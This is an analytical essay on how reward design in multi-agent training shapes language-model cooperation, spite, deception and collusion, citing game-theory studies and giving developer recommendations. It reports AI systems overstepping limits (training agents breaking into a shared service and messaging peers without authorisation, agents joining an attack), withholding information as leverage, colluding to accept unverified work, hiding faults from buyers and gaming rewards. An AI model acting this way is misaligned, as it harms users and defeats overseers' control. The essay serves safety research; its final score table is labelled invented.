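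A model that cooperates once may not keep cooperating for 200 rounds. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared single decisions with 200-round play in seven games, with copies of each model playing one another. In single decisions in a public goods game, fully trained models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than models from the training stage before. Over 200 rounds this difference disappeared, though the results varied widely between model families. The results were more consistent in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to accept a lower payoff so that everyone benefits. In all seven families, the fully trained model cooperated less, relative to the model from the stage before, over 200 rounds than in a single decision.

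Agents often cooperate less when the prompt contains a longer record of earlier rounds, an effect named in *The Memory Curse*. Liu, Du and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which one model withholds cooperation after a bad round, its partner sees that and does the same, and neither readily starts cooperating again. A longer record keeps earlier bad rounds in the prompt.

They also showed different models the same records from a public goods game and asked for one more decision. Seeing the records lowered contributions by 12 to 16 points on average, even when the prompt said that this was the last round, when punishment could no longer change anyone's behaviour. Although this resembles revenge, the test can't reveal spite, because keeping the money always earned more than contributing it, so the models gave up nothing by retaliating.

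### What later training changes

The same study comes closest to testing persistence. Liu, Du and colleagues tested 21 published models, three from each of seven families: a base model trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. The table gives average rates of giving in a prisoner's dilemma where a player can pay to benefit two others, then the effect of a longer record across six games.

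| Stage of training | Giving when it does the most good | Giving when it does the least good | Change in cooperation when models see 40 past rounds instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54% | 54% | −1 point |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 16% | 13% | −8 points |
| Trained on preferences or rewards | 12% | 9% | −11 points |

Most of the change came from fine-tuning on examples, and the further drop in the last stage was small enough to be due to chance. This was ordinary assistant training, not training in games, so later training can evidently change how models treat co-players even when it doesn't include other agents.

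The base models may not have had a cooperative trait to lose. They gave about half the time no matter how much good it did, as a model choosing at random between two options would. In other games, such as the volunteer's dilemma, they cooperated well over half the time and responded somewhat to what they would lose by cooperating, so they were not choosing at random in every game. Some of the decline after fine-tuning probably comes from models learning to understand the payoffs, and the rest may be a real loss of willingness to cooperate.

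The Nemotron-Cascade family has seven published training stages, so the traits can be followed for longer. Every later stage reacted worse to a long record of past rounds than the base model did. A late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation again, both in single decisions and in repeated play, but the sensitivity to past rounds remained. A developer who checked only the general level of cooperation would have thought the earlier change had gone.

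A direct test of persistence would be to train two copies of a model under different payoff rules, then give both the same later training. If the copies cooperated in 70% and 30% of games before the later training and in 55% and 45% after it, the gap would have shrunk from 40 percentage points to 10, so a quarter of it would have persisted. Tennant and colleagues did something similar when they switched from selfish to moral rewards, but their aim was to remove the trait. Nobody in these studies has tested whether a competitive or cooperative habit lasts through months of unrelated work on code and mathematics.

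### Reasoning, capability and help that costs nothing

Several results suggest that models that reason more, or that score higher on general tests, may cooperate less. Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times as often as the older GPT-4o Mini, and warned that a company upgrading its purchasing agent could get a very different negotiator.

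Comparing two models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, since their developers changed much else. Tewolde and colleagues also found that recent models without reasoning, such as Qwen3-30B, defect in single rounds as readily as those with it. They speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested the same model with and without reasoning before it acted, and found that Llama 3 70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting when it reasoned. But the prompt identified mutual defection as the equilibrium, so reasoning may simply have led the model to act on that hint.

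In all these games a model can gain by defecting, so a more capable model may defect because it understands the game better. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this incentive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Across eight models, general capability did not predict the number of tasks completed (correlation 0.16).

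Yadav and colleagues then tried to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from incompetence. In one version, software made all the requests, so an agent mainly had to answer them. In another, software answered every request, so an agent only had to ask for what it needed and submit its work. Scores are percentages of what perfect play would achieve.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
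|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly when others' help was guaranteed, but copies of o3 did not help each other that way. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output.

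The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. When the agents made their own requests, it answered about 95% of them and completed three times as many tasks as it did with automatic requests. Automating the requests must have done more than remove the need to ask. Perhaps it flooded the agents with messages.

o3's notes suggest that it withheld information because it expected to trade it for something, not out of spite. Trading was pointless, since everyone could share without losing anything. o3 behaved as if it were in a mixed-motive negotiation, even though its instructions described a common goal. One would expect this kind of misreading from a model with too much practice at bargaining, but the experiment doesn't show how o3 was trained, and human text also contains plenty of bargaining.

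### The case against more prisoner's dilemmas

If new labels can halve a model's cooperation, testing it on more prisoner's dilemmas may reveal little about how it would behave in a real negotiation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues this at length. Toy games are too simple to generalise from, but in a complicated simulation it is hard to tell a lack of cooperation from a lack of general ability. Models also react to wording that has nothing to do with incentives, and their training data includes discussion of the classic games. They may also recognise an artificial game as a test and change their behaviour.

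The Foundation adds that current models are not very strategic, so their cooperation may be accidental. This objection is weaker for the recent models in *CoopEval*, which defected consistently in single rounds and cooperated when the rules made it profitable. Doing so takes some strategic understanding. The other objections still apply to these models.

As an alternative, the Foundation proposes studying separately the properties that make up cooperation. These include altruism, a preference for ending up ahead of others, keeping commitments even when doing so is to the agent's disadvantage, and how easily others can exploit the agent. Researchers would have to measure how strongly a model has each property and, separately, how that property affects outcomes when agents interact. A test of one property can use many short, varied tasks, which makes it easier to rule out an effect of wording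 and harder for the model to recognise what is being measured.

The choices between two finished deals described earlier are a test of this kind. Researchers could vary the labels, stakes and partners across a set of these choices, and repeat the set after every stage of training.

The Foundation acknowledges that the approach depends on choosing the right properties and defining them well. It would still run full simulations, but to check predictions. If a model scores low on exploitability and high on keeping promises, its behaviour in a simulated market should match the predictions based on those scores. Properties can also interact, so an altruistic agent that is easy to exploit may leave a group worse off than a selfish one that honours contracts.

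### Six traits under three payoff structures

The table below lists what each payoff structure teaches. It relies on studies that trained agents under a known payoff rule and on OpenAI's account of its own training, because tests of finished models can't supply this information. "Shown" means the trained agents had the trait, or clearly lacked it, with partners or in games absent from training. "Suggested" means the evidence comes only from the training game, or something other than the payoffs could explain it. "Untested" means these studies report no suitable measurement, though one may exist in less visible work.

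A cell marked "shown" is a modest claim, because most of the evidence comes from tests with new partners in a familiar game. Conditional cooperation appeared only with special training methods or a wide range of partners. None of the entries means that the trait would survive later training.

| Trait | Constant-sum | Mixed-motive | Common-payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination skill | Suggested: small gains in collaborative question answering (Yuan and colleagues) | Shown: more deals with human partners (Liao and colleagues) | Shown: better play with strangers after training in varied kitchens (Jha and colleagues), though Agapiou and colleagues' cooking agents failed with new partners |
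| Conditional cooperation | Untested | Shown: agents cooperate with cooperators and resist defectors (Piche and colleagues); small networks learn it from varied partners (Weis and colleagues) | Shown to be missing: models trained on summed rewards keep giving way to greedy partners (Piche and colleagues) |
| Exploitation | Suggested: a model learned to beat a fixed opponent, as its game required (the SPIRAL study) | Shown: agents take more from partners that never retaliate (Piche and colleagues) | Untested where the agent could gain at a partner's expense |
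| Deception | Suggested: more false claims in most sales and election contests, perhaps because persuasion paid (El and Zou) | Suggested: one model learned to lie to its training partner (Piche and colleagues), but false statements fell in another game (Liao and colleagues) | Suggested to decline: fewer false statements between partners (Liao and colleagues) |
| Spite | Untested | Untested | Untested |
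| Loyalty to peers | Untested | Untested | Suggested: fewer reports of wrongdoing to outsiders (Zarov and colleagues) and unauthorised help between agents whose training rewards are undisclosed (OpenAI) |

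## Choosing incentives when building environments for frontier models

Developers have to choose payoffs even though no one has run the experiments that would best guide them. Any environment with more than one agent rewards some way of treating the other agents, even if its developer only meant to teach coding or bargaining. To choose deliberately what the environment rewards, a developer has to decide how it wants the agents to treat each other before setting the payoffs.

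### Which trait, and toward whom

"More cooperative" is too vague a goal, because a model meets other agents in very different relationships.

| Other party | Behaviour to aim for | Risk if training goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| An assigned teammate | Shares information and does useful work | Obeys anyone who sounds like a colleague |
| Another user's agent in a negotiation | Stays honest, and cooperates while the other side does | Gives away what its own user wanted |
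| An agent on a separate task | Leaves it alone and keeps to permitted channels | Ignores a genuine warning |
| An agent whose work it checks | Accepts only what the evidence supports | Rejects everything |
| A person affected by a deal | Avoids costs the person has not agreed to | Blocks deals over trivial side effects |

OpenAI's models learned to collaborate with teammates on a shared task, and the company believes that this habit then spread to agents on separate tasks. If a model trains only with teammates, nothing in its training teaches it to distinguish them from other agents. Developers could also train models with strangers, rivals and agents whose work needs checking, and state the relationship in the prompt. The case for this approach is based only on OpenAI's interpretation of its own training records, without a controlled comparison. The model might also learn a superficial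 cue, such as the presence of a messaging tool, and treat anyone who can imitate the cue as a teammate.

### Which payoff structures to mix

Researchers who build self-play systems, such as Liu and colleagues, value constant-sum games because they provide an automatic curriculum. Training on these games has improved scores on reasoning tests, but the studies that found this did not measure how the trained models treat others.

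Macé and colleagues advise replacing zero-sum games wherever other tasks can teach the same skills. They would also remove games like Chicken, in which spite can work as a threat, and search for situations that provoke conflict so that training can penalise spiteful responses. They make an exception for safety methods that need opponents, such as debate, in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. They also worry about contests between groups, because selecting groups on relative performance could favour hostility to outsiders.

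The argument against competitive training is theoretical, and two-player constant-sum games may not select for spite. Most of GameSmith's gains in reasoning came from imitation rather than self-play, so a developer with good alternative tasks may lose little by skipping the competitive stage. But those tasks have to teach the same skills. A model never trained against an opponent may be easy to deceive, and ordinary mathematics problems won't correct that.

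*Same Method, Different Task*, a paper from Amazon Web Services, argues for mixed-motive training instead. It starts from the premise that a model trained to predict text can describe conflicts of interest without ever having had a stake in one. Shared rewards don't create that stake, because cooperation is only a problem for an agent that could do better by defecting. The paper recommends games with persistent consequences, in which a damaged reputation stays damaged and used resources don't come back.

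The paper's pilot does not test this advice. It placed 540 agents, running Claude, Llama and Nova models, in groups of four that drew on a shared stock for eight periods. In one version, each agent had a reserve, paid 20 units per period to keep operating and left the game for good if the reserve ran out. Under this rule, Llama and Nova agents changed how much they said they would take when others took little. Claude agents took so little that 13 of 60 went bankrupt. However, the models received no training, and the software granted every request in full, so no agent's choice affected another's outcome. The paper acknowledges that its environment contained no dilemma.

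*Same Method, Different Task* measures success by whether cooperators, free riders and punishers appear in roughly human proportions. That makes sense for simulating a society, but the measure would need to change for training an assistant, because a developer has no reason to reproduce the 30% or so of people who free-ride in such experiments. Permanent removal is also a questionable incentive, because it rewards whatever keeps an agent in the game, including hoarding.

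Other developers rely more on training the model's character directly. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often not enough. Its best interventions taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or used richer descriptions of Claude's character. Training Claude on documents about its constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have, improved results on alignment tests that looked nothing like the documents. Training on stories about AIs behaving admirably also improved these results.

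OpenAI has evidence for a related approach. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The Decoder reports that these scenarios made up only a small share of the training data and that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including ones on honesty, reward hacking and mental health. This is the broadest evidence of transfer for any of the four recommendations, although two of the three models in Samyani and Jozdien's replication showed much weaker effects. The evidence also doesn't show whether good character survives later training in games. Piche and colleagues' language models started with cooperative habits and lost them once selfish play earned more.

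The recommendations serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. A reasonable mix would keep constant-sum contests for skills that need an adversary, such as resisting attacks, and use mixed-motive games for most dealings with outsiders. Teams would share a reward only within an assigned task. Character training could come before and after the games, with the same tests at each stage. No experiment has compared such a mix with the alternatives. Training on this mix could also produce a model that simply works out how each game is scored, which is one reason to test for reward-seeking.

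### The reward-sharing weight and the scoring rule

A weight w that makes cooperation the best choice in one game can fail to do so in another, as the thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma showed. If w is too low, selfish play remains the best choice, and if it is too high, the model learns to give way to anyone. The developer therefore has to choose w separately for each environment, by calculating which actions it makes best against a cooperative partner, a greedy partner and a copy of the model. These calculations show exactly which actions the reward favours, but they are less reliable for predicting how the model will behave in other settings, since Tennant and colleagues' models learned to pick the cooperative action even where it lowered the joint total.

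Macé and colleagues recommend selecting models on absolute performance, so that an agent cannot improve its standing just by making others do worse. The mathematics behind this is sound, but nobody has tested its effect on spite in language models. But if most partners never retaliate, the agent with the highest absolute score will be the one that exploits them best. A fixed panel of partners helps if the developer also records what each partner earned. A model that reaches 50 points by leaving its partner with 17 should not rank above one that reaches 45 and leaves its partner with 40.

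### How advantages are normalised

The chosen weight affects what the model learns only if the training algorithm preserves it. The algorithm does this when it compares each seat's reward with rewards for the same seat in independent games. If it instead compares the rewards of players within one game, any weight below 1 gives them an incentive to compete.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify the effect of a small bonus for cooperation. Suppose a model fails all four attempts at a task but earns a bonus of 0.01 in one of them for sharing information. The rewards are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.0025 and a standard deviation of about 0.0043, so the advantages are 1.73 for the attempt with the bonus and −0.58 for the others. The advantages would be the same if one attempt in four had solved the whole task. On problems that the model always solves or always fails, the bonus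 alone would determine the advantages.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small extra reward at each step for prediction. The algorithm pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts and divided the rewards by their spread. This cancelled the small coefficient meant to keep the extra reward minor, and the resulting advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. A cooperation bonus could be amplified in the same way, leading agents to send one another endless messages that look helpful.

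One remedy is to normalise the task reward and the bonus separately, then multiply the bonus by its weight. Another is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, though this makes training somewhat less stable. For teams, Feng and colleagues suggest normalising each agent by its own statistics, but this does not protect a small bonus inside one agent's reward. Developers have more reason to check this step than most of the other choices, because they can print the advantages before training and see whether they match the intended incentives.

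### Who the co-players are

Training a model only with current copies of itself takes few resources, but it teaches the model little about partners that behave differently. Adding older copies helps in some games. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, agents had to train with older copies to avoid greedy play in Split No-Comm, but removing those copies made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split.

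The panel should include partners that reciprocate, partners that are always greedy and partners that never retaliate. A model needs partners that never retaliate to learn restraint when exploitation is safe, but they teach restraint only if the reward penalises exploiting them. Otherwise the model gets practice at exploiting them. Some model families should appear only in tests, so that success doesn't depend on knowing the partners' habits from training.

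Partners that are still learning create a further risk. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, two ordinary learners each settled at about 1 point per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent trained to influence its co-player's learning reduced the co-player's score to 0.1. A developer who lets agents earn reward from changing one another should therefore check what each agent earns.

### Stopping without losing

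Some of the unauthorised communication at OpenAI began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to use files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to break into a shared software service and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent on a similar task left a note in the same service asking other agents for a missing file. As far as OpenAI's description shows, neither agent could have earned its reward by reporting the fault in its task.

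Suppose an agent earns 1 for succeeding at a task, whether honestly or through a forbidden shortcut, and 0 for failing. If stopping also earns 0, even a shortcut with a tiny chance of success beats stopping. Raising the reward for stopping to 0.3 would deter shortcuts that work less than 30% of the time, but it would also make the agent abandon hard, legitimate tasks that it could solve 20% of the time.

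Paying only for correct reports reduces this problem. Suppose the agent thinks that a task is broken with probability β, and a correct report earns r while a wrong one earns nothing. If it carries on honestly, it succeeds with probability p when the task is sound. Reporting is then better when

rβ > p(1 − β)

If the penalty for a false report, p, is 0.2 and the reward for a correct one, r, is 1, the agent should report a fault once it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance of one. That would produce many false alarms. Lowering r to 0.2 raises the threshold to one half. But a correct report also has to earn more than a shortcut would, so a low r only works if the environment blocks or penalises shortcuts. To score reports, the developer needs to know which tasks are broken, and can arrange this by breaking some deliberately.

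OpenAI announced changes along these lines in August 2026. It is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished, and that reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building reinforcement-learning environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that train them to stay within their original task and permissions when they come across exposed credentials, new tools or persuasive peers.

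According to the technical report, OpenAI will expand multi-agent training and testing to make agents robust to messages from unverified channels. The report does not mention any change to how agents share rewards. If summed rewards did teach agents to sacrifice their own scores, the new environments would work against an incentive that is still in place. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with its normal product instructions and software. Such a large effect from something other than training suggests that developers should test models both with and without those protections.

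### Tests before a larger run

A trait is easier to correct in a small run than after months of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence about alignment from smaller ones. In its technical report, the company also promises severity thresholds for deciding whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during training or fix it before the next run.

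For multi-agent training, the tests should include:

- choices between finished deals, to measure how the model values a partner's gain or loss
- games with greedy partners and with partners that never retaliate
- broken tasks, and chances to communicate without permission
- a chance to benefit a peer at a user's expense
- Højmark and colleagues' comparison of models with opposite beliefs about the grader, to look for reward-seeking.

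Each test needs several versions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed models' behaviour by renaming the actions, and Han and colleagues changed it by multiplying the payoffs, so passing one version is weak evidence.

Rare behaviour also takes many trials to rule out. If a model colludes in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no collusion in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after about 300 trials. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. Developers should set the limits before they see the results and keep some tests out of training altogether. Even then, a model that recognises a test may pass it without having the trait, so they have to keep monitoring during the larger run. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

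### When generosity invites exploitation

How much generosity a model can afford depends on whom it will meet. If a share p of partners are copies and the rest are greedy, the earlier results from Trust-and-Split give average scores of

49.9p + 17.5(1 − p) for summed rewards

41.6p + 26.2(1 − p) for Advantage Alignment

The summed-reward model and the Advantage Alignment model earn the same when each is paired with copies of itself about 51% of the time. Below that, the summed-reward model, which is more generous, earns less. To beat the 27.5 points that greedy models average with one another, the summed-reward model must be paired with copies at least 31% of the time, compared with only 8% for the Advantage Alignment model.

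Unconditional generosity is therefore better suited to a developer's own system, where almost every partner may be a copy of the model, than to an open market. Payoffs in an open market also belong to the people the agents represent. An agent that buys a car for a user and gives in to a greedy seller is being generous with the user's money, and the user may not have agreed to that. Raising w to make a model kinder to its counterpart gives the user's interests less relative weight.

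Macé and colleagues consider the possibility that others may offer an AI worse deals if they believe it has become less spiteful, since they no longer fear that it will reject a bad offer out of anger. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small because other agents will often know little about an AI's preferences or will have already settled on their own strategies. The first reason is weaker for a model that millions of people use, because anyone can negotiate with it many times and find out what it accepts.

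Conditional cooperation is the most promising compromise, but it gives up some joint gains, and an agent may start punishing an honest partner after mistaking an error or a language problem for greed. Forgiving a first offence would reduce that harm, but it would also let every new partner cheat once without being punished.

A developer can also change the situation in which agents meet. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde argues that the designer of an open platform cannot assume every participant has received moral training. He recommends tools such as binding contracts, which make cooperation profitable even for selfish agents. He also simulated a population in which more successful models gradually replace the others. On a scale where 0% is the result of universal defection and 100% is the result of full cooperation, average performance fell from 7% to 2% without any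 such tool and rose to 99.9% with contracts.

That is strong evidence for contracts in small games with known payoffs. It is weaker evidence for contracts where somebody has to judge whether a party broke the agreement, such as in a dispute over whether a contractor's code was good enough. Tewolde also warns that more cooperation is not inherently safer, because agents can use the same tools to collude against others.

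### When loyalty turns into collusion

Putting more weight on a peer's payoff makes it more rewarding to join that peer in harming someone else. Suppose two selling agents can hide a fault in a product. Each gains 3 points and the buyer loses 8. If the training reward gives weight w to the other seller and weight v to the buyer, hiding the fault changes each seller's reward by

3 + 3w − 8v

For honesty to earn more reward than fraud, the buyer's weight must exceed 0.375 at w = 0 and 0.75 at w = 1. If the reward leaves out the buyer, no value of w above −1 discourages the fraud. Developers choosing w must therefore also decide whose losses the reward will count, and they can easily leave out users who are not players in the game.

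Some harms are hard to quantify, so a rule about conduct may work better than a weight on the harm in the reward. The best-tested example is Luo and colleagues' reward for verified evidence. They rewarded each of an agent's actions according to the result it influenced. A message earned the average reward of both agents' verdicts, and a private note earned the reward of the agent's next verdict. This matters because the collusion grew through the notes. Before training, when an agent wrote a note loosening the rule, it accepted unverified work next time in 72% of cases. After training, it wrote such notes less than half as often and acted on them 9% of the time.

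The result held when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the length of messages. That is better evidence of transfer than a lower collusion rate in the original game alone. But the training did not change how an untrained partner behaved, so making one checker reliable does not make its partner honest. The method also needs a program that can check whether the evidence arrived. This is easy when the evidence is a complete log, but nobody can write a simple check for whether a colleague has really considered the risks of a design.

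Training agents to distrust their peers also has drawbacks. In the July incident, agents joined the attack because of messages from peers, but they also held back because of some messages. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another refused, saying this would be social engineering outside the sandbox. An agent that ignored all messages from unofficial channels would have missed this objection. A better rule might be that agents can treat such messages as reasons for caution, but never as permission to go further.

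Developers should take particular care with loyalty based on similarity. Tewolde describes other experiments in which models generally cooperated more when told that their partner made similar decisions, even when the similarity score was arbitrary. An attacker could exploit this by claiming to be a copy of the model. Developers should therefore base special trust on verified roles, and limit it to the task for which those roles were assigned. They should also reward agents for reporting wrongdoing to a responsible person, since Avalon's agents, trained without such a reward, became less likely to do so in two of three scenarios. Developers should check that reports are accurate before rewarding them, or agents will learn to accuse one another for points.

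### A negotiation environment at four weights

Suppose a designer builds a game in which two agents talk and then each claims any of four items. An agent that is alone in claiming an item gets it, and a coin toss decides if both claim it. This avoids the vetoes that spoiled the constant-sum version of Deal or No Deal, because every round ends with a division. The values are:

| | Book | Hat | Ball | Pen |
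|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Second agent** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each agent sees only its own values, so it can lie about them, but assume for the calculation that both tell the truth. When the partner also claims an item, claiming it gives the agent half its own value on average and takes away half the partner's. The agent therefore does best to claim the item if

own value > w × partner's value

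At w = 0.5, the first agent leaves the pen to its partner, since 1 is less than half of 4. At w = 1, it leaves the ball as well. The average points in a single round follow from these claims:

| w | Items the first agent claims | Each agent's points with a copy | Agent's points against a partner that claims everything | That partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | All four | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | All four | 5 | 5 | 5 |
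| 0.5 | Book, hat and ball | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 1 | Book and hat | 7 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

Weights of −1 (competitiveness) and 0 (plain self-interest) favour the same claims here, so behaviour in the training game doesn't show which one a model has learned. The designer needs a separate test for spite, such as letting the model give up 1 point to destroy an item worth 4 points to its partner. That option should stay out of the training game, because at w = −1 the reward would favour using it and so train spite directly.

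The designer now trains a copy of the model at each weight, comparing each seat only with the same seat in other games. In the test prompt, the designer tells every version that only its own points count. **All the scores below are invented for illustration**, and each percentage is assumed to come from 1,000 trials.

| Invented test score | Untrained | w = −1 | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
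| Points with a copy | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Points against a partner that claims everything | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Lies about an item's value | 10% | 28% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| Pays to destroy the partner's item | 2% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Agrees with a peer to hide a fault from a buyer | 6% | 7% | 8% | 12% | 25% |

Before training, the designer had set four limits: at least 4.8 points against the greedy partner, lies in no more than 10% of trials, destruction in no more than 5% and hidden faults in no more than 8%. The version trained at w = −1 exceeds the limits on lies and destruction, and the one at w = 0 exceeds the limit on lies. The versions at w = 0.5 and w = 1 are honest with their partners, but both score below 4.8 against the greedy partner and help peers hide faults from buyers in more than 8% of trials. The designer should not scale up any of them, even though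 w = 1 would look like an obvious success on a chart of self-play points.

Given these results, the designer could repeat the game for ten rounds and set the weight to 0.5 in the first round and after any round in which the partner left the agent an item, and to 0 otherwise. If the model learns to play as the reward favours, it will still average 6.5 points with its copies. Against the greedy partner it will earn 4.5 in the first round and 5 in each of the other nine, an average of 4.95, which is within the limit. The designer could also add games with a buyer whose losses count in the reward. With the earlier example's gains and losses and w at 0.5, the buyer's weight would have to be above about 0.56.

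These changes need several new small training runs, because the difference between 0.5 and 1 might come from chance in training, which more test trials can't rule out. The tests should also rename the items, change the size of the payoffs and use partners from other developers. If most runs pass but one still produces a model that hides faults from buyers, the designer should find out why before starting the larger run, because that run will happen only once and could produce the same behavior.
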